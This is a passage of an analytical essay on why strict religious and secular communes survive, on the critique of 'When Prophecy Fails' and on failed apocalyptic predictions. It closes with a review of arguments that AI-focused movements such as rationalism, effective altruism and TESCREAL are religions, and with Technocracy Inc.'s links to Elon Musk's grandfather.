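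A church can see whether people follow a rule. If members must wear odd clothes and avoid alcohol, anyone who came only for the music will probably go elsewhere. The rule also changes how those who stay behave. A man whose clothes make him unwelcome in taverns has less to do outside the church, so he spends more time there and sings more. Everyone gives something up, but they may be better off overall because the others now contribute too. Iannaccone thought a church could be too strict. If it forbids dances and offers nothing in their place, it will lose members who would have sung. Comte's small congregations asked for two hours of prayer a day and offered little in return.

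Anthropologists reached a similar conclusion through the theory of costly signals, which biologists use to explain features such as the peacock's tail. William Irons proposed that religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Such a signal separates committed people from free riders only if it costs the free riders more. Suppose belonging to a group is worth 10 units a year to any member, and its daily rite costs a believer 6 units a year and a sceptic, who is bored by it, 12. A believer would gain 4 by joining and a sceptic would lose 2, so only believers join. Halving the length of the rite would reduce the costs to 3 and 6, so sceptics would join too, while doubling it would raise them to 12 and 24, so nobody would join.

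Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, asks how people can make such sacrifices now for benefits that come much later. He argues that believers and sceptics perceive the sacrifice differently. A believer sees an hour of prayer as time with God, while a sceptic sees it as lost time. The theory therefore relies on belief to make the rite less of a sacrifice for some people than for others.

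This may also be why costly requirements seemed to help only the religious communes. Sosis and Bressler drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that sacred statements bind people partly because experience can neither confirm nor refute them. Suppose a secular commune bans alcohol because drinkers work badly. A member who drinks two glasses of wine and works well the next morning has evidence to challenge the rule. If the rule comes from God, his productive morning is not evidence against it. At Ephrata, an eighteenth-century religious commune in Pennsylvania, the hallways were only 20 inches wide to remind members that the way to eternal life is narrow, a design that a secular group such as the Owenites would probably have rejected.

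The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that a bad harvest does not disprove a religious commune's promise, because members expect their main reward after death. A secular commune promises a better life now, so its members can check the promise against their living conditions.

### Modern communes

More recent data cast doubt on how much religion itself contributes to group survival. Bader and colleagues took 550 North American communes from a 1995 directory and tried to find out which still existed in 2000. They traced 454, of which 85 had closed. In a simple comparison, 86 per cent of the religious communes survived the five years, compared with 78 per cent of the others. That works out at yearly dissolution rates of about 3 and 5 per cent, a much smaller gap than in the nineteenth century. Some of the difference between the periods must come from the sample, since many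 of these communes had survived their most dangerous early years before 1995.

Bader and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older or owned their land. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect, and neither did requiring members to pool their income or pay a fee to join. They wrote that earlier researchers had "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion" about religion.

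That is too strong. The odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes as for the rest before the controls, and still about 1.5 times as high after them. Missing answers had cut the sample from 454 communes to 233, and an effect of that size is hard to detect in so few. Controlling for age is also questionable. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average. If religion helps communes last, we would expect them to be older, and holding age constant would remove part of the effect the regression was meant to measure. The regression does show that religion's advantage among modern communes is modest at most, but even that is somewhat uncertain, because the 96 communes nobody could trace were left out, and many of them had probably closed.

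Rubin and colleagues measured success differently. They asked representatives of 215 living communities, most of them in North America, how satisfied members were with how their community made decisions. The number of commitment mechanisms, such as vows, contracts and abstentions, had no relationship with satisfaction. Communities whose members had an equal part in decisions scored almost a point higher on a ten-point scale. But a question about decision-making is likely to favour groups that share decisions, and communes that had closed could not answer the survey. A strict commune might also last for generations even if its members are dissatisfied with how it is run. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether sacrifices help a group survive, though it is a reminder that members want more than survival.

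### Do strict groups make people loyal, or attract loyal people?

Even a perfect correlation between strictness and survival would not show whether strict rules make members more loyal or attract people who are already loyal. Iannaccone's theory allows for both. If strict groups work mainly by selection, a leader who imposes a dress code on existing members will not make the half-hearted ones more committed, and some of them will leave.

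Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, distinguished between the two readings in a laboratory at George Mason University. Each student received ten tokens and could keep them or put them into an account shared with three strangers. In the ordinary version of the game, players earned one experimental dollar for each token they kept, and each token shared earned all four players 40 cents apiece. Each player earned 16 dollars if everyone shared everything and 10 if nobody shared. But whatever the others did, a player earned more by keeping a token than by sharing it.

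In the sacrifice version, students could ask for a group where the tokens they kept were worth less, from 95 cents down to 55. The lost money went to nobody, just as a day of fasting produces nothing. The experimenters then grouped students who had made similar choices. Keeping a token still paid more than sharing it, so a selfish player should have asked for the smallest sacrifice and shared nothing.

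Participants who chose high-sacrifice groups shared about 7 of their 10 tokens, compared with about 2 in the groups with the smallest sacrifice. In control sessions, the experimenters assigned 40 other students to groups at random. Students assigned to high-sacrifice groups shared only about 4 tokens. Those assigned to low-sacrifice groups shared slightly more in the first round, so the sacrifice had no visible effect of its own in that round. In a later round it did seem to increase sharing, as students in high-sacrifice groups shared 4.4 tokens and those in low-sacrifice groups shared 1.8.

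Much of the benefit therefore came from who joined. Among the students who had played the ordinary game first, none of the 12 consistent free riders later chose a sacrifice group, while about half of the others did. The numbers are small, with only 12 people in the self-chosen high-sacrifice groups in the first round, but the difference between choosing and being assigned was large.

In a summary for their publisher's blog, Aimone and colleagues wrote that sacrifice "does not require a specific set of beliefs, shared identity, or spiritual context". But John Shaver, Sosis and two colleagues studied American fraternities and found that differences in what the fraternities demanded did not explain differences in how much their members trusted one another, according to an abstract reposted by Nuwer, a journalist who tracks hazing deaths. They suggested that secular groups lack repeated rituals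 tied to supernatural beliefs.

The results are compatible if sacrifice has two separate functions, sorting people by how much they are willing to give up and keeping members committed over time. Strangers in a laboratory can sort themselves without a shared creed. But they make the sacrifice for only an hour or two, while a commune needs its members to keep making it for decades. A sacred reason may help them do so, though neither study tested this.

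In *Does Hazing Actually Increase Group Solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through a fraternity's months-long induction and found little sign that harsher treatment brought them closer to the group.

### Experiments with rites

Besides making sacrifices, people at a rite gather, move together and repeat words they know by heart. Researchers have tried to find out whether any of these other activities makes them more cooperative.

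In *Religious Ritual and Cooperation* (2003), Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle compared members of religious and secular kibbutzim (Israeli communes). Two members of the same kibbutz, anonymous to each other, had access to an envelope containing 100 shekels. Each decided separately how much to take. If they asked for more than 100 between them, they got nothing. Otherwise the experimenters increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally. If both took 30, the remaining 40 became 60, and each received another 30, for a total of 60. If both took 50, each had only 50. But a player who expected the other to take 30 could do better by taking more, so taking less was a sign of trust or generosity.

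Members of religious kibbutzim took less on average than members of secular ones, and religious men took less than religious women. The difference between men and women is the most informative finding, because observant Jewish men are expected to pray in a group three times a day, while women's religious duties are mostly private. The men who went to synagogue most often also took the least. Belief alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the women held the same beliefs. But men who like cooperating may also enjoy going to synagogue, and researchers can't rule this out by assigning kibbutz members to prayer at random.

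Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath used random assignment in *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009). In their first experiment, students walked around the Stanford campus in groups of three, either in step or normally. They then played a game where each chose a number and everyone's payment depended on the lowest number chosen, so a high choice paid off only if the others also chose high. Those who had walked in step chose higher numbers. In later experiments, students who sang along to the Canadian national anthem and moved plastic cups in time also cooperated more than students who did so out of time.

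Many other laboratories then ran similar experiments. Miriam Rennung and Anja Göritz combined 60 of them in a 2016 meta-analysis and found that moving together had a medium-sized average effect on both helpful behaviour and attitudes, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, if half of a control group scored above a certain level, roughly 70 per cent of those who had moved together would.

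The true effect may be much smaller. In most of these studies the experimenters knew which participants were supposed to become more cooperative, and Rennung and Göritz found that this affected the results. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, noted that several replications with better controls had failed. They also described the synchrony tasks to people who had never performed them and asked them to predict the effects. The predictions matched the published findings, including findings of no effect. Participants in the original experiments could have made the same predictions and behaved accordingly. Moving together may still have an effect, but the 60 experiments are much weaker evidence for it than their number suggests.

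*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), by Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues, studied real rituals at the festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius. During the festival, some Tamil Hindus have needles and hooks put through their skin, then spend hours carrying or dragging heavy shrines to a hilltop temple. The researchers paid people 200 rupees to answer questions, then let them privately donate some of it to the temple. People who had just taken part in a collective prayer gave about two-fifths of the money, while those who had just taken part in the ordeal gave about three-quarters, and gave more the more pain they reported.

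People who had walked alongside without being pierced gave at least as much as those who had suffered, which a simple account based on personal sacrifice does not easily explain. Watching others suffer for a shared cause may be enough to make people generous, in which case a movement needs only a few members to make great sacrifices. But the researchers did not assign people to the prayer or the ordeal, and giving to the temple that has just staged the festival is different from working for a group year after year.

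Invented rituals come closest to what Comte or the Soviet officials were attempting, since nobody has grown up with them. For *When Novel Rituals Lead to Intergroup Bias* (2017), Nicholas Hobson and colleagues made up sequences of hand and body movements. In most of their experiments, participants practised a sequence at home for a week, then played a game in which they could entrust money to people who had supposedly learned the same ritual or a different one. They trusted people with the same ritual somewhat more. In a preregistered experiment, a ritual performed only once, in the laboratory, had no effect. Repetition and elaborateness seem to matter, but even then Hobson and colleagues called their support for the idea modest. The experiments also measured favouritism, which can increase because people trust outsiders less, even if they are no more loyal to their own group.

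### Reading the historical cases

The commune researchers sorted their groups into religious and secular, and a quasi-religious institution doesn't clearly fit either category. Comte's church had no God, but its rules, like Ephrata's hallways, did not depend on results. If a sacred justification makes sacrifices bearable, a sacred Humanity or a sacred law of history might work as well as a god, but the data can't show whether it does. The individual cases are mixed. Enfantin's followers at Ménilmontant believed in a God, wore a uniform, practiced celibacy and did hard manual work, but their commune was still short-lived.

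The signalling theory better explains the Soviet Communist Party. Early members risked prison and exile, so few people joined for the benefits. Once the party was in power, membership helped people get good jobs, while the sacrifices it asked for, such as giving up church, were small for many of them. In the example of the daily rite, this is like raising the value of membership from 10 units to 20, so that both the believer and the sceptic gain by joining. A party that recruits this way will be large but will have few defenders once it can no longer hand out jobs.

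Even if rites help groups survive, leaders may not have adopted them for that reason. A practice can spread without anyone understanding its benefits. If ten communes choose their customs for ten different reasons and only the strict ones survive, a later historian may wrongly conclude that the founders chose strict customs to help their communes last. To know why a leader introduced a rite, historians need evidence of what he said or wrote at the time.

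Saint-Simon and Trotsky both believed that rites hold people together, long before anyone had tested the idea. Saint-Simon wrote that ritual should remind specialized workers of their common interests, and Trotsky thought people would go back to the priest if the party offered them no ceremonies. But the Saint-Simonians were a small circle who already met regularly at a bank when they began to adopt their religion, and no record shows that they worried about drifting apart.

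## Do failed predictions turn movements into sects?

Movements that promise a new society usually predict when or how it will arrive. According to a popular explanation, when the prediction fails, members have given up too much to admit a mistake, so they recruit harder, close ranks and become a sect, meaning a small group that keeps itself apart from the society around it. Recruiting and closing ranks are hard to combine, because a group that wants converts has to let strangers in. The explanation's main source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter describe a group that expected to leave Earth by flying saucer.

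### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife, Lillian. The university dismissed Charles that December for promoting the prophecy too aggressively. The three psychologists and at least five assistants joined the group by pretending to be believers.

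The psychologists expected a failed prophecy to make people recruit harder only under five conditions. Believers must be deeply convinced and must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and believers must recognize that events have done so. They also need the company of other believers. Laughead seemed to fit, because changing his mind would not get his job back. Festinger used "cognitive dissonance" to mean the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, such as "I gave up my career for this" and "this was false". Laughead could reduce the discomfort by finding an explanation for the missing flood, and each convert would reassure him that the explanation was right.

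On the night of 20 December, Martin sent her followers outside several times to meet saucers. They had removed all the metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Early the next morning, she produced what became known as the Christmas message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been refusing most interviews now contacted the newspapers themselves. The book reported that the committed believers had kept their faith and were trying harder to spread it.

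### What the researchers' notes show

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of research notes. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In April 1954 Martin was already writing down instructions from space to spread the news. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the editors who received Laughead's August announcement published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September and a sequel in October. The psychologists' notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to convert some visiting teenagers.

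Kelly's best example is the book's treatment of two visitors. In early December a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book treats the sergeant's visit as a sign of new missionary energy and the salesman's as part of the quiet period before it. The psychologists could have answered that by 18 December a saucer had already failed to arrive at the first appointed time. But that doesn't explain the messages and letters from earlier in the year.

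The observers also influenced the group. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was God's favourite son. When no saucer came, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory, then went back inside and said his own doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin then brightened and began to write the Christmas message. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a mystical dream about a flood, which Martin accepted as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

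Martin's group broke up within weeks. In 1955 she told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message in any of them. He concludes that all the book's major claims are false and that its authors knew they were false.

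The evidence against a surge in recruiting is strong, but the evidence about belief is mixed. Martin had already offered one excuse before Riecken came back, so she might well have produced another without him. Laughead later suggested that their spirits had been lifted instead of their bodies, which is closer to reinterpreting the prophecy than admitting error. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. The group also had other reasons to scatter, since the police were coming and a court was examining Laughead's sanity. The psychologists blamed these pressures for the group's end. They may have been partly right, but the breakup is not evidence that belief would have survived without them.

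The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) in response to a *New Yorker* report on the controversy. The article replies to Kelly's line of criticism and argues that Festinger's theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last forever. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the theory much less useful for explaining sects. Festinger and his colleagues had applied their findings to the early Christians and other movements whose members kept believing for years, which an effect that wears off in a week cannot explain.

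In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's article, one commenter saw the psychologists themselves as a better example of dissonance. By Kelly's account, they promoted their theory more widely after their prediction failed. However, they also had careers to protect, which would be reason enough to publish even if they felt no discomfort.

### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

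Most experiments on dissonance do not involve prophecy. In the most common design, people write an essay arguing for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write it. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further towards the essay's position than those of the others.

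Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. People who could choose whether to write in favor of the proposal did not change their opinions significantly more than people who were told to. Both groups ended up less opposed to the proposal than people who had written a neutral essay. Dissonance could have caused that difference, but people could also have been persuaded by some of their own arguments.

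QOSHE's article objects that even participants in the low-choice group reported a fair amount of choice, so they may have felt dissonance too. The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported even more choice, and that researchers had counted those studies as support. QOSHE's article also asks why the team chose to repeat an experiment from a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had worked. That mixed result counts at least as much against the original evidence as against the team's choice. The successful experiment had ten people in each group, and none of the roughly 100 earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list was preregistered, with its plan published in advance.

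The replication tested whether people adjust their opinions to fit their actions. None of its participants had a cherished belief refuted, and Sleegers and colleagues say they did not set out to disprove the whole theory. A 1975 study, which QOSHE's article cites, comes closer to a failed prophecy. Christians read an article suggesting that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine became firmer in their belief that he was. But the readers decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Unlike Martin's followers, the readers also had large churches to go back to.

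### What happened to other groups

The Millerites are the strongest historical case for the popular explanation. They followed William Miller, a Baptist preacher who calculated from the Bible that Christ would soon return. They expected Christ to raise the dead, judge the wicked and rule over a new Earth without sorrow or pain, according to American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now*. Miller resisted naming an exact day, but some of his followers named several in 1843 and 1844. We Are the Mutants' *There Is No Advantage to Thinking* (2018) explains that Festinger was struck by how the Millerites seemed to grow more fervent each time a date passed.

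The last date was 22 October 1844, which became known as the Great Disappointment. Many Millerites gave up the faith. Others decided the date had been right but marked only the beginning of the end times (*When Trumpian prophecy fails*, Religion News Service, 2020). One such group became the Seventh-day Adventists. *The Persistence of Urgent Apocalypticism Within a Denominationalizing Sect* (Lawson, 1997) notes that its leaders thought Christ's imminent return so important that they put it in the church's name.

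The Adventists organized their church in 1863, nearly twenty years after the Disappointment, so in this case the institution did follow the failed prediction. But the Millerites were already Christians from several denominations. The failure helped turn a religious movement into a separate church, which is a smaller change than turning a school of economics into a church.

Other groups had a variety of outcomes:

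| Group | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites | Christ's return, on several dates in 1843 and 1844 | New dates and growing fervour, then mass departures; a minority reinterpreted the last date |
| Catholic Apostolic Church | Christ's return between 1838 and 1855 | Outlived its prediction, but later died out |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | The end of the world, in 1914, 1925 and 1975 among other years | New dates and reinterpretations; recruiting suffered, but the organization survived |
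| Martin's group | A flood in December 1954 | A reinterpretation within hours; broke up within weeks |
| A Pentecostal group, studied in 1962 | An apocalypse | No surge in recruiting |
| Institute of Applied Metaphysics, Canada | The end of the world | Defunct |
| Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant | A catastrophe in April 1980 | Lost members and enthusiasm; its leader set further dates |

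Of these seven groups, three no longer exist, three set new dates and three reinterpreted the event, with some doing more than one. Only the Millerites are said to have gained strength straight after a failure, and only until October 1844. The Catholic Apostolic Church, unusually, ended because it could not replace its clergy. According to Conway Hall, a London centre for humanist thought, it had made no provision for appointing clergy after the date by which it expected Christ. Its members had a hierarchy before the prediction failed, but their confidence in the prediction left them no way to maintain that hierarchy.

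Seven well-known cases are not a representative sample, and the published reviews have the same weakness. J. Gordon Melton, the historian of new religions, wrote in 1985 that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups. In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson agreed that many groups survive them, although he thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting. Kelly rechecked their examples and found that, of Melton's five survivors, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members and one could not be traced. Both reviewers counted Martin's group as a survivor, and Dawson also counted the Canadian institute, although his own source described it as defunct.

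In a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly finds that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group dissolves. He thinks the true share is higher, because groups that dissolve leave few traces. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 80 break up within a month. Ten years later, a historian may find all 20 survivors but only five of the groups that broke up. She would conclude that 80 per cent of groups survive, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

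However, his argument doesn't rule out that these groups would have broken up anyway, as small groups often do. Kelly himself quotes a historian on how quickly local flying-saucer clubs came and went in the 1950s, some within months. To show that failed predictions are fatal, he would need to compare groups whose predictions failed with similar groups that made none. The record is good enough to reject the claim that a failed prediction usually strengthens a group, but not to measure how much harm it does.

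Recruiting is also only one possible response to a failed prediction. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) argues that scholars have wrongly judged Festinger's study only by whether groups respond this way. But the popular explanation depends on recruiting, because a group that loses members and gains no new ones will not last long as a movement.

### Dates, open-ended forecasts and warnings

Martin made three kinds of forecast in about two years. One was a flood with a set date, and that forecast failed when Chicago was still dry on 22 December. A dated forecast is the easiest kind to check if everyone would be able to see the event. The Adventists kept their date of October 1844 by giving up the claim that the event was visible.

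By about 1956, Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. No single day can refute a forecast like that, but years without the event count against it if the forecaster says how likely the event is. If an economic collapse has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 12 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times), compared with about 82 per cent if the yearly chance is 1 per cent. Twenty years without a collapse therefore favour the 1 per cent forecast by about seven to one. If a forecaster gives neither a date nor a probability, others can test only the reasons for the forecast, such as the claim that machines are reducing total employment.

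The Christmas message said that the group's goodness had prevented the flood, which made the prediction conditional on what the group did. A conditional forecast fails if people ignore the warning and nothing happens, or if they do everything it asks and the disaster comes anyway. If they act and there is no disaster, the warning may have been right or the danger may never have existed. Many reasonable warnings have this form, including some about AI. An engineer may say that a dam will burst unless the owner reinforces it. If the owner does so and the dam holds, other engineers can still test the old concrete or look at similar dams that nobody repaired. Nobody could check Martin's claim in this way, and she added the condition only after the date had passed.

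### Scott and Enfantin

Howard Scott made all three kinds of forecast. His prediction that the Price System would collapse was open-ended, and his prediction of 15 million more unemployed by 1940 or 1942 was dated. His warning that America must start toward a new order before 1940 or fall into chaos was conditional. That warning got an unusually clear test, because Americans did not adopt Technocracy and the chaos did not come.

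Most of the organization's sect-like features predate these failed predictions. Scott founded Technocracy Inc. in March 1933, the same month his prediction that the banks would close came true. By 1936 it may have had all of these features except the grey suits, which members were wearing by about 1940, before some of his deadlines had passed. Failed forecasts may have contributed to the decline and schism of the late 1940s, but members had argued since 1933 over whether to act or wait.

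The Saint-Simonians already had a hierarchy and public rites when Enfantin announced the coming of a female Messiah, so the failure to find her cannot have created the church. Members left afterwards, though they also had other reasons to, and no wave of recruiting followed.

Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failed prediction if they based it on a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's revelations. A disappointed Millerite could blame the arithmetic and still trust the Bible, but Martin's followers had no source other than Martin. This difference may help explain why Technocracy Inc. lasted for decades and Enfantin's church for only a few years. Technocracy members who doubted Scott's dates could still believe his energy figures, while Enfantin's followers had little more than his word that a female Messiah would come.

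Enfantin's prediction of a female messiah produced a rite before it had failed. While he still expected her to come, he set out an empty chair for her beside his own.

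## The argument that AI movements are religious, and the replies

Several movements today are waiting for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These movements resemble Enfantin's followers, who were waiting for a woman. Some critics call them religions, or even a single religion, although the movements oppose one another.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them now work on the risks of AI. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly and without regulation, and they often mock effective altruists for their caution. Some campaigners want to pause or stop AI, including Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligent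 machine to kill everyone. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe building AI as a mission to benefit humanity. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it neglected safety. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct".

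### The argument from likeness

One argument for calling AI movements religious is based on their beliefs. Its premises are that apocalyptic religions have certain features, that writing about AI has them too, and that beliefs this similar are the same kind of thing.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI. The Jewish and Christian believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. Writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil see the biological body as a limit on the mind, and hope people will escape death by copying their minds into computers. Geraci later told AI and Faith that such views were "a perfect match" with Protestant ideas of history and salvation.

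The philosopher Émile P. Torres and Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, have suggested further parallels. Each AI belief in the table is also a prediction about machines or medicine, which the comparison tends to hide:

| Christian idea | Counterpart in writing about AI | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The Rapture | The singularity, when AI surpasses human intelligence | Engineers build such a system |
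| Resurrection | Cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival | Doctors revive a frozen person |
| Heaven | Life without suffering or death, spread across space | Medicine ends ageing, and people settle other planets |
| The Last Judgment | Human extinction | An AI system kills everyone |
| Hell | Roko's Basilisk, a future AI that tortures people who did not help create it | An AI system recreates those people and chooses to punish them |

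The Basilisk is named after Roko, the LessWrong user who proposed it. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it larger and more influential than any formal AI church, but he doesn't say how many people believe in it. He reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea because it had distressed some readers, so the forum was not teaching it as doctrine.

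Epstein anticipates the objection that people who talk this way may be joking. He responds with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing". Cannon evidently means it, but he already belongs to a traditional religion, so his example can't show that atheist programmers are religious.

In *AI and Religion*, Prohl (2026), a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, looks at the users of AI instead of its prophets. Someone who prays has to interpret later events as an answer, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds, at any hour and in personal terms. Prohl thinks this leads people to treat AI as all-knowing and ever-present, as they have treated gods. She defines religion as a cultural practice that makes unverifiable assumptions plausible and effective. It doesn't matter to her whether users call what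 they do religious.

Much advertising would also meet that definition. Durkheim's distinction between a church and a magician's clientele is another difficulty for Prohl, because someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce doesn't join a community with its millions of other users.

The sociologist Stef Aupers supports the comparison more cautiously. In 2001 he interviewed about 40 people in Silicon Valley, including a programmer who said that "everybody who wants to become a god will become a god". Aupers thinks complex software encourages animism, the belief that things have spirits, because even its makers cannot fully predict what the software will do. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he concedes that AI animism has no institutions or established doctrines and that the evidence for it is "overly anecdotal". He replies that scholars' concepts of religion may be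 out of date, but new concepts would not make the evidence less anecdotal.

The third premise is the weakest, because many political movements have the same features. Climate campaigners warn of catastrophe, ask people to make sacrifices and describe a better world. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan points out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan writes "I'm all for religion" if a community working for a better world counts as one.

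The likeness may still matter psychologically, because a person who expects the world to be saved or destroyed within ten years may feel and behave much like a religious believer, whatever their reasons for expecting it. Researchers can check this only by studying the people, not by comparing texts.

### The argument from descent

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan. Extropians, who were most active in the 1990s, discussed uploading minds and settling other planets. Cosmists imagine humans merging with technology, and singularitarians want to bring about the singularity. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to the effects of our actions on the far future.

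Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, left the faith and became a transhumanist, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an apostate and describe TESCREAL as a secular religion.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches a person's general abilities. The argument rests on the premises that the people building AGI got their aims from these ideologies and that those aims have kept the ideologies' character.

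There is good evidence that some of them got their aims this way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Anthropic's early money came partly from backers with ties to effective altruism. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, is married to the company's president and now works there. But Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Globaia, which bases its guide to the seven ideologies on the paper, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

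Brennan accepts that the movements share assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. The acronym can help outsiders understand such assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven movements' ideas as if they accepted them all, even though an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space.

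Torres calls the disagreements a family dispute. Brennan partly agrees, joking that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". A religion can have rival denominations, but no authority could expel both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, or make either recant. Yudkowsky has also reversed himself on the central question. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was good and that people should help make it happen, but he now campaigns to prevent it.

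The premise that aims keep the character of their source is much weaker. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, likens AGI to the philosopher's stone, which the emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money trying to find. But Rudolf also employed Johannes Kepler, who cast horoscopes and discovered the laws of planetary motion. An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, whose book Farrell is reviewing, has a better argument, which is that promises of limitless energy and endless life ignore physical limits. That is an objection to the forecasts themselves and does not depend on any link to alchemy.

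The origins of a movement's ideas can still give critics a reason to look for particular faults. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the TESCREAL thesis to argue that the "humanity" these movements hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalized people. Researchers can test that claim by looking at whom AI systems harm and whose interests their designers consider, without settling where the designers' ideas came from.

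### Technocracy Inc. and Elon Musk's grandfather

Other writers trace Silicon Valley's ideas to the Technocrats. An essay in the Brooklyn Rail cites the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, has imagined a tribe of technologists in matching grey who nod to one another in the street. The essay notes, however, that today's technology leaders do not want to replace capitalism and may not know of the old movement. If they don't know of it, the resemblance is not evidence that their ideas came from the Technocrats.

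The one documented family connection is through Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's maternal grandfather, a Saskatchewan chiropractor who lost his family's farm in the Depression. He joined Technocracy Inc. in 1936 and became its research director for the province, according to *Doctor Strange* (Lorinc, 2025). *Haldeman Chronology* (Keating and Haldeman), a collection of documents that his son helped compile, adds that he was an authorized instructor for Technocracy's study course, supposedly equal to six years of university science, and later led the organization in Canada.

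When the government banned Technocracy Inc. in June 1940, Haldeman bought a newspaper advertisement calling the ban a "tactical political blunder". The authorities arrested him, and a court in Regina convicted him. He resigned in 1941, after headquarters in New York dropped its opposition to communism and called for full economic and military collaboration with the Soviet Union. He then joined Social Credit, a right-wing populist party, and in 1950 moved his family to South Africa.

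Some of the popular evidence for the connection is false. In January 2025 a photograph of a man outside a Technocracy Inc. office circulated on X as a picture of Haldeman. Duke (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Elon Musk's Grandfather Joshua Haldeman At Technocracy Office*, identified the man as Howard Scott.

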